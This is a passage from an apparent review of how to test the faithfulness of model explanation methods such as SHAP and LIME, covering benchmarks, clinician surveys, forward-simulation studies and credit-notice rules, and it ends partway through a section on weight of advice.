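Raj Katakam of Credit Karma, an American personal finance company, took the answers from the data's rule in *AGOP-IxG*. Each dataset has 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Formulas compute a score for each class from the first five or six features, Katakam adds random noise to the scores, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The other features are pure noise. The three tasks use these formulas:

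- **Linear:** each class score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
- **Sparse:** the scores are sin x₁ + x₂², x₃x₄ + x₅, and cos(x₁ + x₂) + x₄².
- **Interaction:** the scores are x₁x₂ + x₃, x₄x₅ + x₆, and x₁x₄ + x₂x₅.

Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on 4,000 of the cases and explained its predictions for the other 1,000. The correct answer for each feature is based on the gradient of the data's formula with respect to that feature, multiplied by the feature's distance from the average. This product is expressed as a share of the total, ignoring signs, so the benchmark can't detect an attribution with the wrong sign.

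The comparison covers four familiar methods and Katakam's own, called AGOP-IxG. AGOP-IxG works like gradient times input, but first multiplies the gradient by a matrix that summarises the network's gradients over all the training cases. This strengthens patterns common in the training data and removes the weakest ones.

The table gives averages over four runs, each with new data and a new network. Rank correlation measures how well a method's ranking of the 20 features matches the correct one (higher is better). The noise share is the fraction of attribution that falls on noise features (lower is better).

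| Method | Linear: rank correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: rank correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: rank correlation | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.066 | 0.516 | 0.244 | 0.534 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.409 | 0.466 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.619 | 0.230 | 0.629 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.526 |
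| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.299 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.536 |

LIME's performance varies the most across the tasks. Its straight-line fit suits the linear task, but it does worst on the other two. On the interaction task it puts 63% of its attribution on noise features, not much better than the 70% from an even spread over all 20 features.

### Problems with the answer key

The highest achievable rank correlation varies between tasks, so SHAP's drop from 0.642 to 0.466 may not reflect a steady decline in accuracy. On the linear task, the correct answer for all 15 noise features is zero, and an explainer that gives each of them a slightly different small number can't reproduce that tie. With the usual treatment of ties, its rank correlation can't exceed 0.76, even if it ranks the five real features perfectly. In the other tasks, each class's formula uses only two to four features.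 If the correct answer covers only the winning class's formula, as it does in the linear task, the maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62 for the sparse task and between 0.62 and 0.70 for the interaction task. SHAP's 0.511 on the sparse task may therefore be close to the best possible score, while LIME's 0.230 on the interaction task is low even relative to these maximums.

A more serious problem is that the networks didn't learn the data's rule. They classified 100% of the training cases correctly, but only 85.1% of the test cases on the sparse task and 84.0% on the interaction task. Katakam attributes the gap to random noise in the labels, which no model could predict. But a network that matches every training label has also fitted the labels that the noise changed. With about 112,500 parameters and 4,000 training cases, it could easily have used the noise features to fit them.

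The results for gradient times input support this explanation. The software computes a network's gradients exactly, and the answer key is also a gradient times a distance from the average. If the networks had learned the data's formulas, this method would have matched the key almost perfectly. Instead, it put 30% of its attribution on noise features in the linear task and 54% in the interaction task. The networks' scores evidently respond to those features, so a method gets a lower score for correctly including them.

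AGOP-IxG may do well because it filters out some of what the network does. Suppose one feature has a gradient of 1 for every patient, and a second has a gradient of 1 for one patient in ten and 0 for the rest. If a patient has a gradient of 1 for both features and is one unit above average on both, the two features matter equally. But AGOP-IxG multiplies the gradient (1, 1) by its matrix and gets (1.1, 0.2), so it assigns them shares of 85% and 15%. Its low noise share is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and its explanations could be misleading for unusual patients.

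The answer key also depends on how a contribution is defined. For x₁x₂ + x₃ at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.8, gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0.8, so x₃ ranks last, while the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so x₃ ranks first. Both describe the formula correctly, but SHAP would lose points against a key based on gradient times input.

Katakam scored only the cases that the network classified correctly, because a network may use different features when it is wrong. This is sensible, but a network can also get the right answer without following the rule behind the data.

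### A near tie on real data

Katakam also ran ROAR, the test that resets top-ranked features and retrains, on two real datasets, one for predicting whether a person has a high income and the other for predicting whether a cardholder will default. The score is the area under the accuracy curve as the share of reset features rises from 0 to 50%, and lower is better. The five methods scored between 0.394 and 0.401 on the income data and between 0.374 and 0.383 on the default data. LIME, the weakest method on the two harder synthetic tasks, had the best score on the default data. AGOP-IxG came last on the income data and third on the default data.

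Katakam's test could hardly have separated the methods, so it gives little support to the conclusion that they identify comparably important features. If resetting features had no effect on accuracy, the areas would be 0.408 and 0.387, so even the best rankings reduced accuracy only slightly. The original network for the credit card default data was right 77.4% of the time, while about 78% of the cardholders in that dataset didn't default. Always predicting "no default" would have done as well, so accuracy was a poor way to find out which features the network used. The comparison also doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline.

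### Additive models as answer keys

Carmichael and Scheirer take the correct answers from the model itself, using additive models, in which each term's correct contribution is its value for the case being explained. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, some with interactions among two or three features, and also trained additive models on real data.

An explanation and the formula are converted to the same quantity before they are compared. In the two-feature Wisconsin regression, the radius term is 1.0 × 18.3 = 18.3, but its SHAP value is +2.0 because SHAP measures the term relative to its average, 16.3. Adding that average to the SHAP value gives 18.3.

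This step matters because an explainer can appear to fail when only the units differ. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* reports that SHAP did not come close to the "ground-truth" of a regression model, for which it uses the model's coefficients. If it compared SHAP values with the coefficients directly, they were bound to differ because they are in different units.

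The table shows the average error on three real datasets. An error of 0 means the explanation's contributions are in the same proportions as the model's, 1 means the two sets of contributions are unrelated, and 2 means they are exactly opposite. MAPLE is a method related to LIME that uses a random forest to decide which cases are similar. Partial dependence sets one feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's output.

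| Data and model | SHAP, independent replacement | SHAP, conditional replacement | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, spline model | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| House prices, additive network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Reoffending, spline model | 0.000 | not tested | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| Reoffending, additive network | 0.001 | not tested | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
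| Home credit, spline model | 0.003 | not tested | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Home credit, additive network | 0.001 | not tested | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |

SHAP with independent replacement is almost perfect, but this is mathematically guaranteed, because for a sum of separate terms the exact Shapley value of each term is its value minus its average, which is what the test checks for. The result does show that the software works. On the random formulas, SHAP was again the best method, but its errors grew with the number of features and interactions, presumably because of approximations such as sampling subsets of features.

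Conditional replacement also credits correlated features, so one would expect it to do worse on the house prices. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that it did worse.

LIME's errors partly reflect how the test converts its slopes into contributions, by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. For f = x² at x = 2, the correct slope is 4, so the test would record a contribution of 8, although the term is only 4. Some of the other failures are harder to attribute to the test. One feature in the house price data is based on the proportion of Black residents in each town, and a network trained on the data used it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), MAPLE failed to detect the feature's effect, and LIME recovered only the effect's average. An auditor using either method to check that network for racial bias could have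 missed it.

The test reveals little about how well explainers handle interactions. When a model has a joint term such as x₁x₂, the explainers give separate numbers for x₁ and x₂, so Carmichael and Scheirer compare only their sum with the term's value. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the attributions (3, 3), (6, 0) and (−10, 16) would all pass, because each adds up to 6. In a network that mixes all its features, every explanation with the right total would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge in their 2021 paper that the test can identify a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

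### Removing the feature everyone expects

Language models can now write explanations of other models' predictions in ordinary prose. They can draw on general information about diabetes, crime and credit, so they can write a convincing explanation without examining the prediction model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the feature that an explanation based on such information would cite.

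They started with three boosted-tree models and retrained each without its most important feature. They removed glucose from the model that predicts diabetes, the number of prior crimes from the one that predicts reoffending, and the loan amount from the one that predicts credit risk. The language model's expectations stayed the same, so an explanation based on them should have become less accurate.

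An evaluator, also a language model, reads the explanation, proposes five changes to the case and predicts the effect of each. Kim and colleagues then run the prediction model on the changed cases and check whether the probability moves in the predicted direction. Guessing would score about 0.5. The score doesn't record whether an explanation still names the missing feature.

| Source of the explanation | Original models | Models without the top feature |
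|---|---|---|
| Language model with no access to the prediction model | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Language model using explanation tools | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| The same, with each claim tested before the final answer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Charts from several explanation tools, with no language model | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The language model with no access got the highest score on the original models, so a high score there is no evidence that an explanation describes the model. After the removal, that language model got the lowest score. The size of its drop is uncertain because the score after the removal is 0.68 in the paper's text instead of 0.60, and the table's three separate results average 0.63.

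The drop also comes mainly from the reoffending dataset, where the score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 in the table (0.54 in the text). For diabetes, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 after glucose was removed. The scoring rule may help explain why the test isn't more sensitive, because a change that moves the probability by less than 0.01 gets half credit. If an explanation wrongly cited glucose and the evaluator changed it, the probability wouldn't move, and the false claim would score as well as a guess.

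The third row of the table shows Kim and colleagues' own method. It splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model, and removes those that fail. Its advantage on these datasets is small, but it was much larger in a computer game, where general knowledge is little help in working out how a particular program plays. Testing the claims there raised the score from 0.17 to 0.46, while asking the language model to reconsider its draft without tests gave 0.18. The score is also calculated by changing inputs and running the model, so it favours a method that does the same.

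### A hospital alarm with a known rule

Some hospital alarms follow a written rule, so they seem to provide a known answer in real data. The Princess Alexandra Hospital in Brisbane uses Between the Flags, which sets a normal range for each vital sign and raises a red flag when a measurement falls too far outside it. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts these red flags up to eight hours ahead, built partly so that its explanations could suggest what was going wrong.

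Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) later compared such explanations with the hospital's records in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. For each correctly predicted red flag, they checked whether the top-ranked feature was the vital sign that later triggered it. They used SHAP on boosted trees and on a neural network. For the network, they also used deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

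| Model and explainer | Top feature matched the trigger | Predictions with an administrative top feature | Matches among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | about 76% |
| Network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | about 79% |
| Network, deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% | about 75% |

The administrative features, such as length of stay, explain most of the difference between the rows. Length of stay can't trigger a red flag, so an explanation that ranks it first always counts as wrong. But the model may well use it, since patients who stay longer may be sicker, in which case the explanation is faithful. The right answer here comes from a later event, not from the model's formula, so the 48% isn't evidence that SHAP misdescribed the trees.

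The test does measure whether the top feature indicates what will go wrong, which a nurse would want to know. Even for that purpose, the figures need to be compared with the score from always naming the most common trigger. If low oxygen caused most red flags, an explainer that named oxygen for every patient would score well.

The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), concludes that such explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help with troubleshooting. The warning about treatment is reasonable whatever caused the mismatches. Some of the same researchers have since studied clinicians' views in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues).

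Running the explainer on the alarm rule itself could provide a stricter test. If a patient has one abnormal vital sign and the baseline values are all normal, that sign should get all the credit. If two signs are abnormal and either alone would raise the alarm, their Shapley values should be equal, as with max(a, b).

### Building a test for one's own model

A modeller can build a similar test in an afternoon. The steps below use the Wisconsin data, with the average sample as the baseline.

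**1. Write a formula on the real columns.** Using the real data keeps the overlap between features, which randomly generated columns would lose. The formula should include an interaction and leave out some near-copies of the features it uses. For example:

score = 1.0 × (radius − 16.3) + 0.2 × (texture − 25.7) + 0.1 × (radius − 16.3) × (texture − 25.7)

**2. Work out the correct answer for each method.** The sample from earlier has a radius 2 above average and a texture 5 below, so the three terms are 2.0, −1.0 and −1.0. The answers are:

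| Feature | Shapley value or integrated gradients | Slope, for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Worst radius | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst texture | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| Each of the other 28 features | 0 | 0 |

**3. The modeller runs the explainer with the settings intended for the real model.** They should compare each feature's signed value with the correct one, because a rank correlation can hide a wrong sign or size. They should check worst perimeter in particular, because it almost duplicates worst radius but isn't in the formula. Any credit it gets is an error, unless the modeller chose conditional replacement.

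**4. Scoring both a perfect and a random explanation.** The perfect explanation's score is the highest a metric can give, which may be well below 1, as it was in Katakam's benchmark.

**5. Making a known change to the real network.** Nobody knows the correct attributions for the network, but some changes to the network have a known effect on them. If the modeller adds 0.5 × (texture − 25.7) to the network's score, the texture attribution for this sample must change by 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5, and the others must stay the same. This holds for integrated gradients and for SHAP with independent replacement. Repeated runs on the unchanged network show how much of any discrepancy is sampling noise.

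**6. Disconnecting a feature.** The modeller can fix worst perimeter at its average just before it enters the network, while still showing the explainer its real values. The output then can't depend on worst perimeter, so the feature's attribution must be zero under the same two methods. The modeller can also test explanations written by a language model by counting how many give worst perimeter as a reason for the prediction, since all of those are false.

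## Asking experts to review the model in a way that can fail

Known-answer tests and perturbation tests don't require expert opinion. Before a hospital adopts a model, developers often also show clinicians some of its explanations and ask whether they agree. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 62 studies, found that 18 explicitly reported clinical validation through physicians' feedback. Three surveys from 2026 show why clinicians' agreement is hard to interpret.

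### Surveys in which nearly everyone agrees

Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, explained a network that identifies white blood cells in photographs. They measured named features such as the roundness of the nucleus, trained a random forest on those features to imitate the network, and computed SHAP values for the forest. Nine haematologists and laboratory technologists looked at 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation, and said whether each explanation matched their own reasoning.

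The reported agreement rate of 96.9% includes people who only "somewhat" agreed. Of the 162 answers, that works out to 127 full agreements, 30 partial ones and 5 disagreements. Three of the five disagreements concerned a single cell, which the dataset labelled a large granular lymphocyte but the reviewers took for a reactive lymphocyte, so they were objecting to the label more than to the explanation.

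The forest gave the same answer as the network for 98.9% of cells, but it may have relied on different properties. A technologist knows that lymphocytes have round nuclei, so will accept "round nucleus" as a reason whether or not the network used roundness.

The model in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) classifies heartbeats from 40 electrocardiogram features. A language model turned the SHAP values into short written reports, and twelve cardiologists rated reports on representative normal and abnormal beats. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The protocol mentions no deliberately wrong reports, so we can't tell whether those would have increased the cardiologists'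 trust just as much.

Khalid and colleagues also point out that the model's top three features are ones a cardiologist would examine first, but their conclusion that it has not learned spurious correlations doesn't follow. People chose many of the 40 features because cardiologists use them, so almost any model fitted to them would have familiar features near the top. A familiar feature can also carry a misleading pattern, as asthma did in the pneumonia data.

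The third survey covers a small network that uses 15 named features to classify whether a patient's diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, asked five clinicians to rate the network's SHAP explanations on seven items. Average ratings ranged from 3.60 to 4.60, and the two items on whether the top features fitted clinical experience averaged 4.60 and 4.20.

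Some of those features fit because they partly define the outcome. Remission in this study means a haemoglobin A1c below 6.5% for at least three months without glucose-lowering drugs, and the network's inputs include the current A1c and the current use of diabetes tablets. Without these and the other follow-up measurements, the AUC fell from 0.889 to 0.760. Algeffari and colleagues discuss the overlap between inputs and outcome, but a clinician's rating wouldn't reveal it, because such inputs are bound to look relevant.

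Their paper also contains an explanation that only sounds right. It attributes one patient's low chance of remission partly to "persisting hyperglycemia (A1c = 5.5%)", although 5.5% is well below the paper's own limit.

### What agreement can still catch

An expert who compares an explanation with what they already know is judging its plausibility. Clinicians may consider plausibility the right thing to judge. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites Bienefeld and colleagues' study of 112 clinicians and developers, in which the developers prioritized the model's interpretability and the clinicians prioritized clinical plausibility.

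Researchers can misuse clinicians' reviews by treating them as evidence of what the model learned. In *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, clinicians compared a blood-sugar model's decision paths with standard protocols. The paper concludes that the patterns reflect real mechanisms and not coincidental correlations. But a coincidental correlation in the data can also match a known mechanism, so comparing the paths with protocols can't show which of the two the model learned.

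These reviews do catch some problems. The blood-cell reviewers found a disputed label, and the doctors in the pneumonia project explained why asthma appeared to lower the risk. Reviewers can also identify confusing displays. Two of the five diabetes clinicians needed help with the SHAP summary plot, and an endocrinologist warned that colleagues might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. Developers would learn more from comments like these than from the average rating.

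### Writing down the expected directions first

In a stricter review, the experts write down whether raising each of about ten features should raise the model's output, lower it or make little difference before they see any explanation. This stops them from persuading themselves afterwards that they expected whatever the explanation shows. If they expect a direction for all ten features, an explanation with random directions would match at least nine of them only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024).

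The form has to ask experts about the effect of changing a feature, and the modeller has to compare their answers with the feature's slope or curve, not with the sign of its attribution. That sign can differ from the direction of the feature's effect, as it did for texture in the Wisconsin sample.

A useful form also includes features that should lower the output or make no difference. Higher values of the Wisconsin features typically go with malignancy, so a cytologist might write "raises" thirty times, and any explanation that showed all thirty features raising the output would pass.

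When an expectation and an explanation disagree, someone should run the model with that feature raised. They should do the same for a few features where the two agree:

| Expert expected the output to | Explanation shows that it will | When run, the model's output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| rise | rise | rises | The explanation is right about this change |
| rise | rise | falls | The explanation is plausible but wrong |
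| rise | fall | falls | The explanation is right; find out why the model does this |
| rise | fall | rises | The explanation is wrong |

An agreement survey can't distinguish the first row from the second. The third row describes the negative weight that Li and colleagues found for "compactness error". That explanation is faithful, and the weight is surprising because the features overlap.

Cheong and colleagues collected something close to such a form by asking experts to rank the features that matter for each cell type. They then ran a ROAR test, removing up to five top-ranked features and retraining the forest. The share of basophils the forest found fell from 97% to 47%, while the share of lymphocytes fell only from 100% to 98%. This shows which features a forest needs to reproduce the human labels, but it gives little evidence about which ones the original network used.

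### Planting faulty explanations

Reviewers can also receive a mix of real and faulty explanations without knowing which are which. The simplest faulty explanation is a scrambled one, which assigns the same numbers to different features. For the Wisconsin sample, "radius +2.0, texture −1.0" would become "radius −1.0, texture +2.0". A cytologist should object that an unusually large radius can't be a reason for calling the cells benign.

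The result to report is the gap between the acceptance rates for real and scrambled explanations. If reviewers accept 97% of the real explanations but only 20% of the scrambled ones, they are evidently reading them, but the 97% means very little if they also accept 90% of the scrambled ones. Earlier experiments give some reason to expect a small gap. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these experiments and reports mixed results. In some, explanations increased people's trust even when they were incorrect, while in others nonsensical explanations reduced it.

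The modeller can also plant a fault in the model itself, for example by reversing the sign of the weight on radius. Reviewers would then see a correct explanation of the altered model, and the modeller would check whether they notice that the model is unsafe. This tests whether the explanations would help people find a real fault.

Neither version tests whether reviewers can recognise an unfaithful explanation that looks sensible. Suppose a network relies on perimeter but is explained as relying on radius. The explanation is medically plausible, so even an excellent cytologist would accept it. Reviewers can find this error only by making a prediction that the model's output could prove wrong.

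### Predicting the model's answer to a changed case

In this check, reviewers study an explanation, the modeller changes the case, and the reviewers predict what the model will now do. The modeller then runs the model and counts the correct predictions. For the two-feature Wisconsin sample, which starts at a probability of 0.50, the questions could be:

| Change to the sample | New probability | Correct answer |
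|---|---|---|
| Lower radius by 2 | 0.12 | falls |
| Raise texture by 5 | 0.73 | rises |
| Raise radius by 1 and lower texture by 5 | 0.50 | no change |

Someone who reads texture's −1.0 as "texture protects against cancer" will get the second question wrong. The third question requires knowing the relative strength of the two effects.

Some reviewers should answer the same questions without an explanation, and only an improvement over this group is evidence that the explanation helped. A cytologist can often guess that larger nuclei raise the prediction, just as the language model in Kim and colleagues' test did well without access to the prediction model. The questions should therefore include some where the model behaves unexpectedly.

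### How correct an explanation has to be

Forward simulation means predicting a model's output from its explanation. Baer and colleagues used it to measure how much the correctness of an explanation matters to the person reading it. They recruited 200 people online and showed them jagged curves that a supposed AI sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the curve the AI had used. The band didn't reveal the class, so people had to look at the shape underneath.

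The researchers shifted the band so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. Each person saw only one of these levels, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | People who could name the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
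| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Participants were clearly less accurate when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, with no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. At 70% or below, no participant scored above 0.75, and almost everyone was close to guessing.

Even when the explanations were 100% correct, only 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 0.8, and many others stayed near chance. Nine of the 23 described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI looked for, so a reviewer may predict well and still describe the model incorrectly.

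People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. At 100% correctness, 59% said they understood how the AI worked, but 37% still said so at 55% correctness, where they could hardly predict it. Within the groups with lower correctness, ratings and accuracy were mostly unrelated. This is the most direct evidence against relying on satisfaction surveys.

The numbers shouldn't be applied in a hospital, because the curves were synthetic, there was no real model, and the participants were lay people with no relevant knowledge. A cardiologist might notice that a highlighted region makes no sense, or might fill gaps in the explanation with medical knowledge and feel sure of a wrong answer. "85% correct" here means the overlap between two stretches of a curve, which has no obvious equivalent in a list of attributions.

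### When people can see the whole formula

A linear model with named features avoids the problem of incorrect explanations, because its weights are the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing the weights helps. In their experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference came from the presentation.

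In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. Evidently, people can find a complete and exact explanation too much to use, even with only eight features.

The experiment also included a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its excessive price than people who could not, even though the weights could have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

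Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual layout, and two further experiments support this. In one, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments, but these were separate experiments that also differed in the amount of practice. The other experiment is stronger evidence because it varied only whether a note pointed out the unusual layout. The note essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights.

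In an expert review, it's better to collect the experts' own judgement before showing them the explanation. It's also worth pointing out unusual feature values, since a faithful explanation of a bad prediction doesn't necessarily make the prediction look bad.

### What people do with attributions

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people reason from attributions on tabular data. Twenty students thought aloud while predicting a model's answers about wine quality, forest type or income. Each case had five named features. Some explanations showed signed attributions, and others showed importance scores without the negative contributions.

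Everyone who saw signed attributions used roughly the same method, adding up the bars for each answer and choosing the larger total. This works well but requires no understanding of the features, because complete attributions and the baseline score add up to the model's output by design. A reviewer who sees "+2.0, −1.0" and a baseline score of −1 can work out the final score without knowing what either feature means. Because high accuracy on this task mostly reflects the ability to add, reviewers should predict the model's output on changed cases without seeing new attributions for them.

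Importance scores led to more varied and sometimes mistaken strategies. One student ignored the wine's values and decided that it was one type whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher importance score than "alcohol". Others stopped using the explanation and watched a few features they had picked themselves.

The researchers turned these strategies into small computer models and matched them to the answers of 335 people online. When people could see importance scores, 22% to 35% of sessions best fitted the strategy that ignores the explanation, depending on the dataset. When people who had practised with signed attributions had to predict without them, only 32% to 65% of sessions fitted the adding strategy. People trained with either type of explanation still outperformed those who had never seen one.

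The percentages are inferences from people's answers, since nobody could observe their reasoning directly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that 14.2% of participants were best described as answering at random. Whoever runs a review should therefore ask the experts how they reached their predictions, because a few minutes of thinking aloud may reveal a misreading that isn't visible in the score.

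### Letting experts edit the curves

Experts who find a fault in an additive model can edit the model themselves with GAM Changer, a tool by researchers at Georgia Tech, Microsoft and elsewhere. The tool displays each shape function and lets a user flatten part of it, redraw it or force it to rise steadily. It recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, shows which patients the edit affects, and keeps a history so that others can see the reason for each edit and undo it.

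In the developers' best-known example, the model predicts death from pneumonia, and its curve for age is uneven among patients in their eighties. Physicians expect risk to increase gradually, so they replace the stretch from 81 to 87 with a steady rise. The edit changes the model itself, so the new curve still describes exactly what the model does.

Editing can make a model plausible without making it right. An irregular stretch of a curve may be noise, or it may reflect a real change in treatment at a certain age. Chang and colleagues couldn't settle a similar question about dips in the curve for blood pressure. Once an expert has redrawn a curve, that expert's approval is no longer evidence that the curve is right.

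Overlapping features can also preserve an effect that an editor meant to remove. Suppose asthma lowers a patient's score by 0.5 and wheezing, for the same reason, lowers it by 0.3. If the editor sets the asthma curve to zero, a patient with both still scores 0.3 too low. The editor has to look for related features and run the model on typical patients after the change.

You can't always tell from accuracy on past data whether an edit was right. Removing the asthma effect, for example, makes the model slightly worse at predicting the recorded deaths but safer for deciding whom to send home. A careful editor therefore writes down the reason for the edit and the number of patients affected, and gets approval from an expert who didn't draw the curve.

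### A checklist for clinical explanations

In 2025 the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a list of what such studies should evaluate and report. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, based it on a qualitative study of the ethical risks in developing clinical AI tools and on recent literature. It has 14 items:

| Item | What to report |
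|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the explanations are for |
| 2. Domain relevance | Whether they concern the clinical task, from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant" |
| 3. Reasonableness | Whether they fit clinicians' reasoning, from "very incoherent" to "very coherent" |
| 4. Actionability | Whether a clinician can act on them, from "not actionable" to "highly actionable" |
| 5. Correctness | The share of explanations that match a ground truth |
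| 6. Confidence | How uncertain they are, for example after resampling or retraining |
| 7. Consistency | How far they change with the design and the model, and whether signs agree for each patient |
| 8. Robustness | How the study combined several explainers, if it did |
| 9. Causal validity | Whether the method can capture causes |
| 10. Narrative reasoning | How the explanations relate to the course of a patient's illness |
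| 11. Bias and fairness | How the study used explanations to look for unfair treatment |
| 12. Troubleshooting | How the main features differ between right and wrong predictions |
| 13. Interpretation | What the findings mean in light of earlier research |
| 14. Limitations | What the explanations can't do |

The checklist is more demanding than an agreement survey. Items 2 to 4 each have a four-point scale, and Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the ratings into a single score. Items 6 and 7 require refitting that exposes unstable rankings.

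However, no item measures whether the explanation describes the model. "Correctness" comes closest, but it compares explanations with a ground truth, the way one measures a model's accuracy. By that standard, as in the group's earlier study of hospital alarms, an explanation that correctly reported the model's reliance on length of stay would count as wrong.

A note to item 4 could make this worse by recommending that screens for clinicians show only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others such as length of stay as optional context at most. That keeps the display short, but if length of stay is the main reason for a prediction, the clinician sees an explanation that leaves it out. A safer display would show the total contribution of the hidden features on one line. The checklist also needs a fifteenth item for reporting a perturbation test or known-answer test of the explainer.

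### What a lender and an applicant can check

Outside medicine, people's access to the model varies widely. A lender's validator, an employee who checks models before and during use, can run the same tests as a modeller. An applicant who was refused credit sees a few stated reasons and perhaps a credit report.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

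The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or below the average of all applicants. These are two baselines, and they can produce different notices. In this invented example, higher points are better:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
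|---|---|---|---|
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant falls short by 10 points on credit use, 5 on length of history and 7 on recent enquiries, so an accurate notice of the top two reasons would list credit use and recent enquiries. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 14, 17 and 8, so an accurate notice for the same score would list length of history and credit use.

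A validator can recompute the score from the stored values, confirm that the notice follows the lender's chosen method, and change each stated factor to see how the decision changes. Repeating this for a sample of refusals would reveal any stated reasons that the model never used. The applicant can't run these checks. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute an error, such as a late payment that never happened. But they can't find out whether correcting it would have changed the decision, or whether the lender left out a more important reason.

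In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers request a human review and an explanation when a lender assesses them automatically.

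The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The lender's validator can confirm this kind of what-if explanation by running the model once, but the applicant has to trust the lender unless a regulator or court obtains access to the model.

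## Measuring what explanations do to clinical decisions

To find out whether an explanation helps doctors make better decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without it, preferably by the same doctor before and after seeing the model's advice. Agreement surveys measure only what people think of an explanation, and forward simulation measures only what they learn from it.

### Weight of advice

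When the decision is a number, such as a dose, a common measure is weight of advice. It is the fraction of the distance from a person's first answer to the model's advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

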